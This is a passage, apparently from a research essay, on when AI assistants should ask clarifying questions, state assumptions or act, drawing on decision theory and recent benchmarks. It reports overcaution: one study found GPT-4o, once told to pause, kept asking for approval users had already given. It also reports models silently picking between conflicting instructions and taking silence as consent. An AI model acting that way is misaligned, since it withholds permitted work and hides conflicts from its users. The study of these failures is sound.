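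Horvitz assigned a utility to each option, both for when the user wants the service and for when they don't. The expected utility of each option is a straight line when plotted against the probability that the user wants the service. The lines cross at two thresholds: the program does nothing below the lower one, asks between them and acts above the upper one. The limits *c*/*K* and 1 − *c*/*A* are these thresholds in the special case where a correct guess loses no utility and a question loses the same amount whatever the user wants. Horvitz lets the loss from a question depend on whether the user wants the service, which makes sense if being asked about a calendar is more annoying for someone who doesn't need one. The thresholds can also change with circumstances. For example, an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should be more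 certain before it acts.

The underlying idea, the value of information, is older. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, attribute it to a 1961 book by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer and a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard. The value of a question is the expected result of choosing after hearing the answer, minus the expected result of choosing now. For a question *q* with possible answers *y*, Dong and colleagues write this as

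VoI(*q*) = Σ P(*y*) *V*(*b* after *y*) − *V*(*b*)

Here *b* is the assistant's belief about what the user wants, and *V*(*b*) is the expected utility of the best action given that belief. The assistant subtracts a penalty for asking from the value of each candidate question, then asks the question with the highest result if that result is positive. In the ticket example, a reliable answer reduces the expected loss from 2.4 to 0, so the question is worth 2.4, or 1.4 after subtracting the penalty of 1.

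This formula also covers cases with more than two interpretations. The children might be missing the whole weekend, missing only Saturday night, or coming to everything, and the assistant can compare the value of asking about Saturday with the value of asking about the whole trip. A question has no value if the same action would be best whatever the user answers.

### Estimating the probability of a change

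One way to estimate *p* is to have a language model imagine how users would answer. Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, use a method called INTENT-SIM:

1. The model writes a clarifying question about the request.
2. It generates ten answers that a user might give.
3. A second model groups the answers that mean the same thing.
4. The share of answers in each group serves as the probability of that reading.

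In one example, the model has to translate "There, on the trunk." Six in ten simulated answers refer to the back of a car and four in ten to a storage chest. For the jazz request, the model might ask whether the children are coming on Saturday night. If four of the ten simulated parents mention a babysitter or grandparents, *p* is 0.4.

Ten samples are enough for a rough decision. If the model's true share is 0.4, only about 5% of ten-sample sets would give an estimate outside the range that justifies asking about the tickets. The bigger problem is that the simulated users may not resemble real ones. Zhang and Choi tested how well INTENT-SIM identified requests where clarification would improve the model's response. It scored between 0.50 and 0.63 in six tests, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the best test, which used factual questions and GPT-3, clarifying the 30% of requests it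 ranked highest gave 49% of the improvement from clarifying all of them. In the other five, the figure was between 15% and 37%, while choosing at random would give about 30%. The tests used GPT-3 and Llama 2 models, which are now several generations old, and none of the requests followed an earlier goal.

In REVOIR, a language model proposes several possible goals for the user instead of possible answers, five in the question-answering test, and scores how well each goal fits the conversation. This suits a possible change of goal, because the model can include the standing goal among the candidates and score it using everything the user has said so far.

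The model can also state its uncertainty as a number. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) prompts an AI agent to rate its uncertainty about the request from 0 to 1 and to ask whenever the rating reaches a set threshold. The prompt suggests considering whether a real user would be happy with any valid option or probably has a particular one in mind. This takes little computation, but it relies on the model's judgement of its own uncertainty.

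The assistant needs to account for how rare changes are, whichever method it uses. Suppose that 1% of messages contain an implicit conflict, and that a detector finds 80% of these conflicts but raises false alarms on 20% of the other messages. Only about 4% of its alarms would be real. The ticket example requires a *p* of at least 0.17, so an alarm alone wouldn't justify a question. The assistant would need further evidence from the conversation, or a mistake would have to be more than 25 times as bad as asking a question.

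### Information gain

Another approach is to ask whichever question would tell the assistant most about the user's goal. Researchers measure uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 bits when the assistant is certain and 1 bit when two readings are equally likely. The expected information gain of a question is the average amount by which its answer reduces entropy. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, write it as

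E[*H*(*G* | *x*) − *H*(*G* | *x*, *Q*, *answer*)]

where *H* is entropy, *G* is the user's goal, *x* is the conversation so far and *Q* is the question. When *p* is 0.4, the entropy is 0.97 bits, and a reliable answer removes all of it. If one answer in ten is wrong, the expected gain falls to 0.51 bits.

Computing this exactly would mean considering every goal a user could have, so Deng and colleagues use a shortcut in training. They measure how much the question and its answer raise the probability the model assigns to the true goal. This gain is zero if the model doesn't ask, and it can be negative if the question only adds distracting text. A small model trained this way raised the average success rate of five AI agents on customer-service tasks from 23.6% to 27.3%, while adding 0.3 steps per task. The shortcut requires knowing the true goal, which is possible with a simulated user but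 not with a real one.

Information gain doesn't measure how much the information matters. Suppose the assistant knows that the parents are equally likely to want red or white wine. Asking which they prefer would gain a full bit, slightly more than asking about the children. But the restaurant will have both, so the answer is worth almost nothing. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), an agent should ask only when the largest expected information gain outweighs the burden of the interaction. To apply that rule, a designer has to decide how much of the user's time a bit is worth, and a bit about the children is worth far more than a bit about wine.

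Entropy is also the same at *p* = 0.12 and *p* = 0.88, so a single uncertainty threshold can't separate the two cases. In the ticket example, the assistant should keep the old goal at 0.12 but ask at 0.88. Wasted tickets are worse than a lost evening, so it needs to be more certain before it adopts the change.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with two methods that try to reduce uncertainty, one based on information gain and the other on an entropy threshold. When the first answer ended the conversation, the other two answered about as well as REVOIR, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In a separate test, an assistant had to cook for simulated people with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When REVOIR had examples of other users to draw on, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, about 6 percentage points more than an assistant that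 always asked.

### When the estimate is wrong

An estimate of *p* is well calibrated if, for example, the goal has changed in 40% of the cases where the assistant estimates 0.4. The rule can still lead to the right choice when the estimate is somewhat off. When the true probability is 0.4, an assistant that estimates 0.2 or 0.8 will still ask about the tickets. If it estimates 0.1, it will keep the old goal and lose 2.4 on average, instead of the 1 it would lose by asking. If it estimates 0.95, it will buy the tickets and lose 6 on average.

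Overconfident assistants ask too little because their estimates are too close to 0 or 1, outside the range where a question is worthwhile, while underconfident ones ask too much because their estimates are too close to the middle. The results of Wang and colleagues suggest that models will often set *p* too low, since they tend to treat an implicit conflict as an ordinary continuation. The rest of the calculation can't correct for this error.

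Dong and colleagues checked models' calibration in two guessing games. In one, the model identified an animal by asking yes-or-no questions, and a correct answer earned 1 point. In the other, it diagnosed a disease, and a correct answer earned 10 points. The models were reasonably calibrated about animals but less so about diseases, where more points were at stake.

They then varied the penalty for each question. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.05 points, their value-of-information method averaged 5.01 points and the best simpler strategy averaged 3.65, even though they had tuned the simpler strategies to the task. At a penalty of 0.10, the best simpler strategy averaged 2.28 and their method averaged 1.38. At 0.20, their method averaged −0.96, below the 0 points from asking nothing. With accurate estimates, the method shouldn't do worse on average than asking nothing, so its estimates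 of how much questions would help were probably too high.

### Do people weigh uncertainty against cost?

*Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on when people choose to ask. In the first, 125 participants read scenes such as a customer walking into a bar and asking, "What drinks do you have?" The bar offered either two or four drinks in each of two categories, such as cocktails and soft drinks. Participants learned either that customers were equally likely to want either category or that they almost certainly wanted one of them. Participants could list everything, list one category, or ask what the customer was looking for.

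Uncertainty about the customer's preference made the odds of people asking a clarifying question about five times as high when the list was long. When the list was short, uncertainty made no clear difference to how often they asked. They tended to list everything instead, which works whatever the customer prefers, so they had little reason to ask.

Tsvilodub and colleagues explained these choices with a model based on expected regret, the amount someone can expect to lose by acting now instead of with full information. They note that this equals the value of perfect information. In the ticket example, expected regret is the 2.4 lost by keeping the old goal. According to their fitted values, expected regret was 0.32 when the list was long and the preference uncertain, and between 0.11 and 0.17 in the other three conditions. People became more likely than not to ask at 0.18. Versions that left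 out uncertainty or cost fitted the data worse, but the full model also missed some patterns, such as a tendency to choose the category mentioned last.

The second experiment had 120 participants, two of whom the researchers excluded. The participants imagined following instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets, and rated how likely they were to respond in various ways. Mistakes were trivial in some scenes, like opening the wrong cabinet, and serious in others, like breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

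Some uncertainty raised the rating for a clarifying question by about 20 points out of 100, but more uncertainty did not raise it further. The rating for acting straight away fell by about 26 points with some uncertainty and by another 8 with more. People seemed to have a threshold for asking, as the rule recommends, while their willingness to act declined gradually.

The evidence that people consider how serious a mistake would be is weaker. Serious consequences raised the rating for a question by only 4.5 points. The rule also implies that uncertainty should matter more when mistakes are serious, but uncertainty raised the rating by about the same amount in the serious scenes (21 points) as in the trivial ones (19 points). The participants were imagining these situations, and might have asked more readily if they had been holding a real sledgehammer. The experiments also didn't vary the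 burden of asking, so they can't show whether people weigh that burden, *c*, as the rule requires.

### When the losses are only roughly known

An assistant will rarely know *A*, *K* or *c*, and Tsvilodub and colleagues point out that there is no obvious common scale for a long-winded answer and a broken door. But the rule depends only on the ratios *A*/*c* and *K*/*c*. A designer can estimate these by asking how many questions a typical user would answer to avoid a particular mistake, and even a rough estimate is enough to decide many cases.

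In the ticket example, halving both *A* and *K* narrows the range of *p* in which the assistant should ask to between 0.33 and 0.8. Doubling the cost of a question has the same effect. The assistant should still ask at *p* = 0.4 after either change, but not after both.

The assistant can often decide whether to ask by looking only at the smaller of the two losses. If it is no greater than the loss from asking a question, the assistant should never ask, however bad the other mistake would be. For example, if buying the wrong tickets would be a disaster but an unwanted family dinner would hardly matter, the assistant should book the dinner without asking. If the smaller loss is more than twice the loss from asking, some value of *p* justifies a question.

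An error in the estimates could more easily change the decision about the draft. If its losses were 3 instead of 1.5, the assistant should ask at *p* = 0.4. But keeping the old goal would then have an expected loss of 1.2, compared with 1 for asking, so not asking would add only 0.2. In general, when a small error in the estimates changes the best option, the options were nearly equal.

Designers can also set the thresholds directly instead of estimating losses. LookOut let users choose how confident the program had to be before it asked or acted. Horvitz notes that such thresholds still imply a judgement about losses. An assistant that both edits drafts and buys tickets would need different thresholds for each task, since a setting that suits one would make it ask too often or too rarely during the other.

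Rough estimates fail when a loss could be off by a factor of ten. If the jazz tickets are refundable, *A* might be 1 instead of 10. Adopting the change would then lose only 0.6, and the assistant should buy the tickets without asking. It can check whether they are refundable by reading the venue's refund policy, without bothering the user. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* makes a related distinction: looking things up can't reveal what a user wants, but asking users for facts they may not know wastes the limited number of questions they will tolerate.

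## Choosing between a question, a stated assumption and silent action

An assistant that can't estimate probabilities and losses well could follow a fixed policy instead. It could ask whenever it is in doubt, follow the latest message, keep the standing goal until the user clearly revokes it, or act on its best guess and tell the user what it assumed. There is a good argument for each policy, and OpenAI's guidance for its models draws on all four.

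### Asking whenever there is doubt

Only the parents know whether the children are coming on Saturday night. Asking also limits the assistant's loss. In the ticket example, the loss from asking is the same whichever guess is right, and far smaller than the loss from either wrong guess. An assistant that always asks doesn't need an accurate estimate of *p*, which is an advantage because models often fail to detect conflicts at all. The ideal assistant in Luo and colleagues' benchmark follows this policy.

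Most doubts may be unfounded. If only 4% of a detector's alarms are real, as in the earlier calculation, the questions burden users more than the wasted tickets or lost evenings they prevent.

Frequent questions may also make users' answers worse. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, warns that repeated requests to confirm trivial actions could teach users to approve everything automatically. After saying "yes" to ten such requests without thinking, the parents would then answer the question about the children the same way.

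OpenAI therefore recommends this policy only for some situations. Its models should lean towards asking before a potentially costly action if the request seems at odds with what the user wants, or if the user may have made a mistake, such as leaving out a "not". Buying late-show tickets for a holiday with small children fits that description well, but just adding the show to a draft doesn't.

### Following the latest message

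People change their minds without withdrawing what they said before. Someone who writes "make it twelve pages" expects the assistant to drop the earlier two-page limit, and would be irritated if they had to cancel it first. The latest message is also the most recent evidence of what the user wants. Following it is predictable too, since a user who gets the wrong result knows that one more message will fix it.

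OpenAI's version of this rule is that an instruction stops applying when a later message with the same authority contradicts it, overrides it or makes it irrelevant. The developer of a product has more authority than its users, so a user can't cancel the developer's instructions just by sending a later message.

The rule works for explicit revisions, but it doesn't resolve the family trip example. The jazz request doesn't directly contradict the request for quiet places that the children can enjoy, so the assistant still has to judge whether it overrides that request.

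Users also give instructions that they intend to apply to later requests. Suppose the user with the leaflet had written, "Whatever I ask you to add, keep it to two pages." If they later ask for the research hypotheses, an assistant that lets the leaflet run to three pages has followed the latest message but ignored the page limit, which the user still wanted.

### Keeping the standing goal

The user usually put more thought into the standing goal than into the latest message. The parents described their weekend over several messages and approved an itinerary, then mentioned the jazz show in passing. Most follow-up messages extend the existing task. Keeping the goal also protects requirements that users don't think to repeat, such as a child's nut allergy mentioned twenty messages earlier.

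When a model can't tell whether the user is following up or changing the subject, OpenAI leans toward having it assume that the earlier context still matters, if that is plausible given cues such as the time between messages. A request for a jazz show one minute after the itinerary is probably about the trip, but the same request three weeks later may not be.

Applied strictly, though, the policy would make users cancel every old requirement by name. For example, an assistant could unreasonably refuse to plan an adults-only evening until the parents wrote "forget the children".

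Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses to train its Claude models, asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, without favoring either the old goal or the new message. Offering a single word would be too literal if someone asks for a word that means "happy", because they may want several to choose from. Someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed, so rewriting the argument would be too liberal. Keeping the content is an unstated requirement that still applies after the new request. Claude should also consider the aims behind a request. A person who wants help with code presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude has reason to point out problems beyond the one it was asked about. By analogy, an assistant planning the trip might add the jazz show and mention that nobody is looking after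 the children.

OpenAI gives an example closer to a possible change of goal. A user who is fed up with being passed over for promotion asks for a resignation letter and plans to quit tomorrow, but has previously said that saving for a home and having a stable income are top priorities. In OpenAI's recommended reply, the assistant raises these priorities before drafting anything. Once the user understands the concern, the assistant should respect their decision.

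The concern is reasonable, but the pause seems unnecessary. A draft letter does no harm until someone sends it, so the assistant could write the letter and mention the savings in the same reply. The user would then have the letter without delay, along with a warning in case they hadn't thought about the money.

### Acting on a stated assumption

If the assistant usually guesses correctly, stating an assumption spares most users from answering a question. OpenAI makes this the usual approach. It says the model should attempt the task and mention what information would improve the result, unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the task is too unclear. The model should also try to fill gaps from the context, files or the web before asking the user.

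Three of OpenAI's examples show how this works:

- A user asks about popular colleges in Rochester. The assistant should list those in Rochester, New York, and offer to help if the user meant a different Rochester. Asking "New York or Minnesota?" counts as a violation.
- A user asks who is on the roster of the Giants. Here the assistant should ask which team they mean, because there are Giants in baseball, American football and Japanese baseball. But if it has stored the fact that the user supports the San Francisco Giants, it can answer for that team.
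- A developer asks for Python code to be translated into JavaScript, with no text except the code. The assistant should assume that the code will run in Node.js, a common environment for JavaScript, and write this in a comment inside the code.

The first two presumably differ because one Rochester is a much more likely guess than the other, while several teams called the Giants are plausible. The third shows that an assistant can state an assumption even when the user has left no room for conversation. An itinerary could likewise include the line "Babysitter arrives, 6:30 p.m. (not yet booked)".

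These examples come from the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec. OpenAI has revised it at least twice since, but the summaries in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention no change to the rule about clarifying questions. The rule is a guideline, OpenAI's lowest level of authority, so users and developers can override it explicitly or implicitly.

Models also may not follow published guidance. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the Spec is partly a target and that the company's models don't fully meet it yet. In *SpecEval* (2025), OpenAI models judged their own replies against 46 of the company's rules and rated roughly three quarters as compliant. Those models are now old, and an average over 46 rules is weak evidence about any single rule.

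### When a stated assumption costs less than a question

The earlier cost calculation compared asking with two silent options. A stated assumption adds the possibility that the user notices the mistake and corrects it. Let *s* be the cost of the notice, which is mostly the user's effort in reading it. Let *e* now be the probability that the assistant chose the wrong reading, rather than the probability that the user gives a wrong answer. If the reading is wrong, the user corrects it with probability *d*, and the repair costs *r*. If nobody corrects it, the loss is *L*. The expected loss is then

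*s* + *e*[*dr* + (1 − *d*)*L*]

Suppose the assistant keeps planning for the whole family, books an early dinner, and writes, "I've assumed the children are with you on Saturday evening." As before, there is a 0.4 chance that this is wrong, and the loss from a wasted evening is 6, so keeping the old goal silently has an expected loss of 2.4. Suppose also that the loss is 0.2 for the notice, 1 for changing the booking, and 1 for asking a question.

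| Chance that the user corrects a wrong assumption (*d*) | Expected loss from the stated assumption |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 2.4 |

The notice is better than silence if more than one user in ten would correct the mistake, but it is better than a question only if more than eight in ten would. In general, a notice beats silence when *ed*(*L* − *r*) is greater than *s*. It beats a question that costs *c* when *d* is greater than

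[*L* − (*c* − *s*)/*e*] / (*L* − *r*)

provided that *L* is greater than *r*.

The comparison with silence is slightly unfair, because some users would spot the family dinner in the itinerary without a notice, and a notice is valuable only for the extra corrections it produces. If three in ten would spot it unprompted, the expected loss from silence is 1.8, and the notice has to raise that share above four in ten to be worthwhile.

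Flagging every small guess isn't worthwhile either. If the assistant is only editing a draft and *L* is 1.5, stating the assumption has an expected loss of 0.62 even when nine in ten users would correct it, compared with 0.6 for silence. That difference is trivial, but if the assistant adds ten such notices to every reply, users will learn to skip them, and *d* will be lower when a notice matters.

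A notice doesn't help if it arrives after the damage is done. Once the assistant has bought non-refundable tickets, repairing the mistake costs as much as the mistake itself, so *r* equals *L* and the user's correction saves nothing.

### Do users correct wrong assumptions?

The case for stated assumptions depends heavily on *d*. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when users don't correct a model's mistakes. They used an existing benchmark that splits a request into pieces. The model received either the whole request at once or one piece at a time from a simulated user. They arranged the pieces in a logical order so that the sequence itself wouldn't cause confusion. The tasks involved code, databases, actions and mathematics, and each model attempted every task five times.

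The simulated users don't object when the model fills a gap with a wrong guess. They provide the next piece of information, and the model may then treat the lack of an objection as agreement and build on its guess.

All three models did much worse in these conversations. GPT-5.2's average score fell from above 90% to 48.5%, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking's fell from 94.7% to 60.8%, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 86.9% to 53.6%. Scores fell even for stronger models and those that reason at length before answering.

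Liu and colleagues then added a second model, a "mediator", which reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request for the assistant. To guide the mediator, they compared failed conversations with successful complete requests for the same tasks, and had a language model turn the differences into a short list of rules. One rule is to assume that a user who hasn't explicitly approved the previous solution isn't satisfied with it. Another is to collect details only from the user's messages and ignore the assistant's speculation. The mediator raised average scores by 20 to 24 percentage points, more than half of what the models had lost. With GPT-4o-mini, a memory tool that stored and retrieved facts from the conversation recovered only about 3 points.

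Liu and colleagues attribute the lower scores to information missing from the conversation, which they argue a larger model couldn't supply. The mediator's success suggests that this is only part of the explanation. It was given the same conversation as the assistant, plus a few general rules, so much of the necessary information must have been there already. An assistant should therefore reread what the user has said, separately from what it has assumed, before deciding that it needs to ask. The mediator's gain might be smaller with real people, though, because the rules came from conversations with the same kind of simulated user.

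The experiment shows how much harm uncorrected assumptions can do, but it doesn't measure how often real users leave them uncorrected, because its simulated users were designed to be passive. Those users also never changed their goal, and the experiment didn't compare clearly stated assumptions with unstated ones. Liu and colleagues expect real people to be more persistent, rephrasing a request until the model gets it right. So *d* is probably well above zero for most users, but the experiment doesn't show that it reaches the 80% needed in the dinner example.

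Despite these results, Liu and colleagues defend provisional answers, arguing that guessing is a sensible response to training that rewards helpfulness, and that users generally expect an immediate answer and dislike repeated questions. They may be right about what users like, but they didn't test it. If users are as passive as the simulated ones, a provisional answer is a good choice only when an uncorrected mistake does little harm. Either way, an assistant shouldn't treat silence as approval. If the parents reply to the notice about the children with "Great, and where should we park?", they may have agreed with it or never read it.

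### Which instruction models follow

Models may not follow the policy a company recommends. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tests what models do when instructions contradict each other. Its benchmark has 1,080 scenarios, each with up to five instructions that no reply can satisfy together. For example, one instruction might ask for field names in the style "fieldName" and another for "field-name". The instructions come from different sources, such as the developer, the user, a tool, or a note saved from an earlier session.

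The researchers tested 14 models with publicly available weights, most of them both with and without extended reasoning, giving 26 configurations. A program classified almost 1.9 million replies by which instruction the model had followed. The percentages below exclude replies that followed none of the instructions.

When an instruction from the user and a saved note were in the same message, models followed whichever came first in 72% to 95% of replies, compared with 23% to 63% when the two were in separate messages.

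The model families also differed. In conflicts between the user, a tool and a saved note, the Qwen 3 models followed the later instruction in 69% to 89% of replies, compared with 60% to 81% for Qwen 3.5 and 51% to 58% for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight family. Qwen 3 therefore comes close to a policy of following the latest message. The two gpt-oss models followed the user over the tool in 69% and 77% of replies. A model that always did this would follow the later instruction half the time, so the nearly even split between earlier and later instructions doesn't mean that gpt-oss chooses at random.

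The position of the task mattered too. Qwen 3 followed the later instruction 17 to 29 percentage points less often when both instructions came before the task than when the task came first or between them. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a model may treat an instruction that follows the task as a correction. A possible change of goal normally comes after the task, so these models may be especially inclined to adopt it.

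When two instructions conflicted, the models' replies rarely mentioned it. No configuration flagged the conflict or hedged in more than 2.92% of the replies that followed one of the instructions. The rest followed either the new instruction or the old one without comment, depending on the model and the layout. Laddha and colleagues searched for fixed keywords, so they may have missed some unusually worded warnings, but probably not enough to change this finding.

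The study didn't include proprietary models such as Claude or the GPT models in ChatGPT, and most of its instructions were single lines from different sources, which differs from a user changing their mind over a long conversation. But a contradiction between two naming styles is much more obvious than one between a jazz show and a family weekend, so models that don't mention the naming contradiction are unlikely to mention the other unless someone trains or instructs them to.

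### Combining a question with an assumption

An assistant often doesn't have to choose between asking and assuming. It can ask about the children and, without waiting for the answer, do the work that is useful on both readings. Whether the parents have booked a babysitter or forgotten about bedtime, they still need a plan for Saturday morning and Sunday. OpenAI recommends asking and starting preliminary work at the same time where possible. This removes most of the delay, which is one drawback of asking. It works less well if the children may be missing the whole weekend, because little of the work would then suit both readings.

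Offering two versions of Saturday evening, as suggested earlier, lets the user pick one instead of answering a question. This works for a short passage, but reading two versions of a twelve-page leaflet would take longer than answering almost any question. It also doesn't work for purchases, because the assistant can't buy two sets of tickets and let the user choose between them.

The assistant can sometimes choose an action that is easy to undo. When a user asks to delete old promotional emails, OpenAI recommends that the assistant suggest archiving them instead, so that the user can recover any that matter. For the trip, the assistant could reserve seats that the parents can cancel without charge. A reversible action lowers both *r* and *L* in the formula, so a stated assumption becomes safer even if the user is slow to notice a mistake.

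The assistant can also state its assumption before doing the work. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Thinking, a model released in March 2026, can present a plan at the start of its reply, and the user can redirect it while it works. A correction at that point leaves little to redo. But the user has to be watching, and people often give an assistant a long task so that they can do something else.

Designers of telephone systems faced a similar choice decades ago. A system that booked flights by voice often misheard callers, so it had to check what it had understood. With explicit confirmation, it asked: "You want to fly to Boston. Is that right?" With implicit confirmation, it included its understanding in the next question: "What day do you want to fly to Boston?" This saved a step if the caller wanted Boston, but a caller who wanted Austin had to interrupt and object. Designers could use implicit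 confirmation when the speech recogniser's confidence was fairly high and explicit confirmation when it was lower.

An assistant planning the trip could confirm explicitly by asking, "Saturday evening is just for the two of you, right?" It could confirm implicitly by asking, "For your evening without the children, would you prefer the eight o'clock show or the ten o'clock one?" The user has to read the second question to answer it, so they are more likely to notice a wrong assumption there than in a note below the itinerary. But a user in a hurry may reply "ten", and the assistant will then seem to have confirmed something the user never considered. Implicit confirmation is therefore risky when the next step is a purchase.

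Explicit confirmation has a similar weakness when it covers many points at once. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks an assistant to book a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the assistant lists the dates, the hotel area, the transfers and other details, and asks whether they are right. The list also includes a preference for non-stop flights and a budget of $4,000, neither of which the user mentioned. The user can correct everything in one reply, but a user who skims the list and writes "go ahead" has also approved spending up to $4,000. The assistant could reduce that risk by separating the details it inferred from those the user gave, so the user knows which ones to check.

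## Timing and wording the question

An assistant that has decided to ask still has to choose when to ask and what to say. A vague question is little use at any time, and even a clear one is little use after the assistant has acted, for example by buying concert tickets. The system in *When to Ask, When to Answer* separates these choices. One model writes both a question and an answer, and a separately trained component picks which to send. If one model did both jobs, training it not to ask at a bad moment would also change how it words its questions.

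### How quickly an answer loses value

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how much a late answer helps. They used 84 tasks from *LHAW* (2026), a collection of long tasks for AI agents with some necessary information removed. For each task, they counted how many actions a model needed when it had complete instructions. They then ran the incomplete version and supplied the missing information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that number of actions. A typical message was "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agents couldn't ask questions, so the results don't depend on whether they noticed that something was missing.

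The tasks came from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas (using software tools), TheAgentCompany (simulated office work) and SWE-Bench Pro (repairing code). The table shows how often, in percent, at least one of three attempts succeeded. "Goal" means what the agent should produce, and "input" means which data it should use.

| Missing information | Given at the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never given |
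|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| Goal, TheAgentCompany | 20 | 11 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal at the 10% mark was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but most of the benefit was gone by 30%. These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% mark came after the first or second action. In one task, the agent had to export data for a spreadsheet but wasn't told at first that the user wanted a CSV file. By the halfway point, two of three models had committed to a different format and had to discard three to five actions. By 90%, all three had finished the task in the wrong format.

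Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about inputs stays useful until about halfway through a task. The MCP-Atlas figures offer little support for this, because providing the information 30% or 50% of the way through raised success by only 3 percentage points, or about one case in 28. The researchers also write that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but on SWE-Bench Pro, agents that learned the goal at 90% succeeded in 71% of cases, compared with 46% for agents that never learned it. Late information may still have helped because code is easy to revise. Some of these tasks also needed only one action, so all five messages arrived at once. On TheAgentCompany, timing made little difference, probably because agents usually failed even with complete instructions.

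To explain why answers lose value, Gulati and colleagues propose an upper limit:

value at time *t* ≤ value at the start × (1 − *C*(*t*))

Here *C*(*t*) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing information. If 30% of them do, the answer can keep at most 70% of its original value. The formula assumes the agent can't undo those actions, which is true of buying non-refundable tickets but not of drafting an itinerary. An assistant should therefore consider how much work it would have to redo, not just what percentage of the task it has finished.

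### Asking about a change that appears mid-task

In these experiments the information was missing from the beginning, so the ideal time to ask was near the beginning. But a sign that the user's goal may have changed can appear at any point. If the jazz request arrives when the itinerary is nearly finished, the assistant has had no reason to ask earlier. It should then ask before doing more work that depends on the answer.

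Models often wait longer than that. Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany in which agents could ask a simulated user for missing details. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 of its 100 sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. In 72% of the 75 sessions with a question, the first one came between 25% and 50% of the way through. The agents had been told that information might be missing and that they should ask for it, so they weren't asking entirely on their own initiative. Newer models may behave differently.

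Asking late may not have caused these agents to fail. Claude asked later than GPT-5.2 on average but succeeded in more sessions (11% compared with 3%). TheAgentCompany is also the benchmark where timing made little difference. The sessions don't show how much the models would have gained by asking sooner.

### Working while the question waits

If the assistant can work on the rest of the trip while its question waits, it may have reason to ask sooner. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) shows this mathematically. In the paper's model, an agent lacks one piece of information that may or may not be in its records. In each period, the agent can search the records or do a unit of other work, and the user may or may not be available to answer a question.

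In one example, the user is available half the time and the records have a 50% chance of containing the answer. An agent with no other work should search first and ask only if the search fails, but an agent with one unit of work left should ask immediately. If the user is available, the agent can work while the user answers, and if not, it can search. Asking immediately raises the probability that the user has to answer from 50% to 75%, but the task finishes sooner. An agent that asks more questions may therefore be using its time better.

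The agent can also withdraw a question if it finds the answer first. In the same example, allowing withdrawal reduced the average total cost only from 3.60 to 3.55, where each period of delay adds 1. For the family trip, the assistant could ask about the children, continue planning Sunday, and check the family calendar if the user doesn't reply. If the calendar shows "Grandma has the kids" on Saturday evening, the assistant no longer needs an answer. Wang, Liu and Wang assume that any answer the agent finds is correct, but a real calendar may be out of date.

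The assistant must still hold back steps it can't undo. In *Nexus* (2026), which describes software for running AI agents, an agent can retrieve past records while it waits for confirmation, but an action that needs the user's consent has to wait. So the assistant can look up show times and compare restaurants, but it shouldn't buy tickets. If it has already started a purchase when the jazz request arrives, it also needs to check what happened on the booking site. As *Nexus* points out, cancelling the wait for a remote action doesn't prove that the action stopped.

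*AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents refrain from acting when they should, also gives an agent credit for completing the safe parts of a task without doing the dangerous one. An assistant that planned all of Sunday and left Saturday evening open would meet that standard.

*Richard* (2026), a voice assistant for long-running tasks, handles changes more conservatively. If the user revises a request while it is working, it records the revision, finishes its current attempt using the old version, and waits for confirmation before applying the new requirements. This makes it clear which version the assistant is following. The delay hardly matters if each attempt takes a minute, but if an attempt takes an hour, the assistant could spend most of that hour on a plan the user no longer wants.

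### Making the assistant pause

Telling a model to pause before important actions can make it pause too often. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) tested this with 144 simulated tasks in personnel management and computer operations. In 120 of them, the agent lacked information or permission it needed. In the other 24, the user had supplied everything, including explicit approval.

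Without special instructions, GPT-4o avoided 53% of the unjustified actions and completed 19 of the 24 approved tasks. When instructed to pause in risky situations, it avoided 83% but completed only one approved task, because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian then moved the check into software that intercepted each action, looked for missing details, and used a separate model to judge whether the user had approved the action. With this software, GPT-4o avoided 90% of unjustified actions and completed 22 approved tasks.

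With the instructions, GPT-4o completed one approved task, down from 19. Claude Opus 4.6 also completed fewer, while GPT-5.4-mini and two Gemini models completed slightly more. With only 24 approved tasks, small differences may be due to chance, but GPT-4o's drop is too large to explain that way.

For the trip, a check attached to the "buy tickets" action would leave the assistant free to edit the itinerary. It would also catch the purchase if the assistant had missed the conflict, but not a bad plan that involved no purchase.

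### Confirmations the user requests in advance

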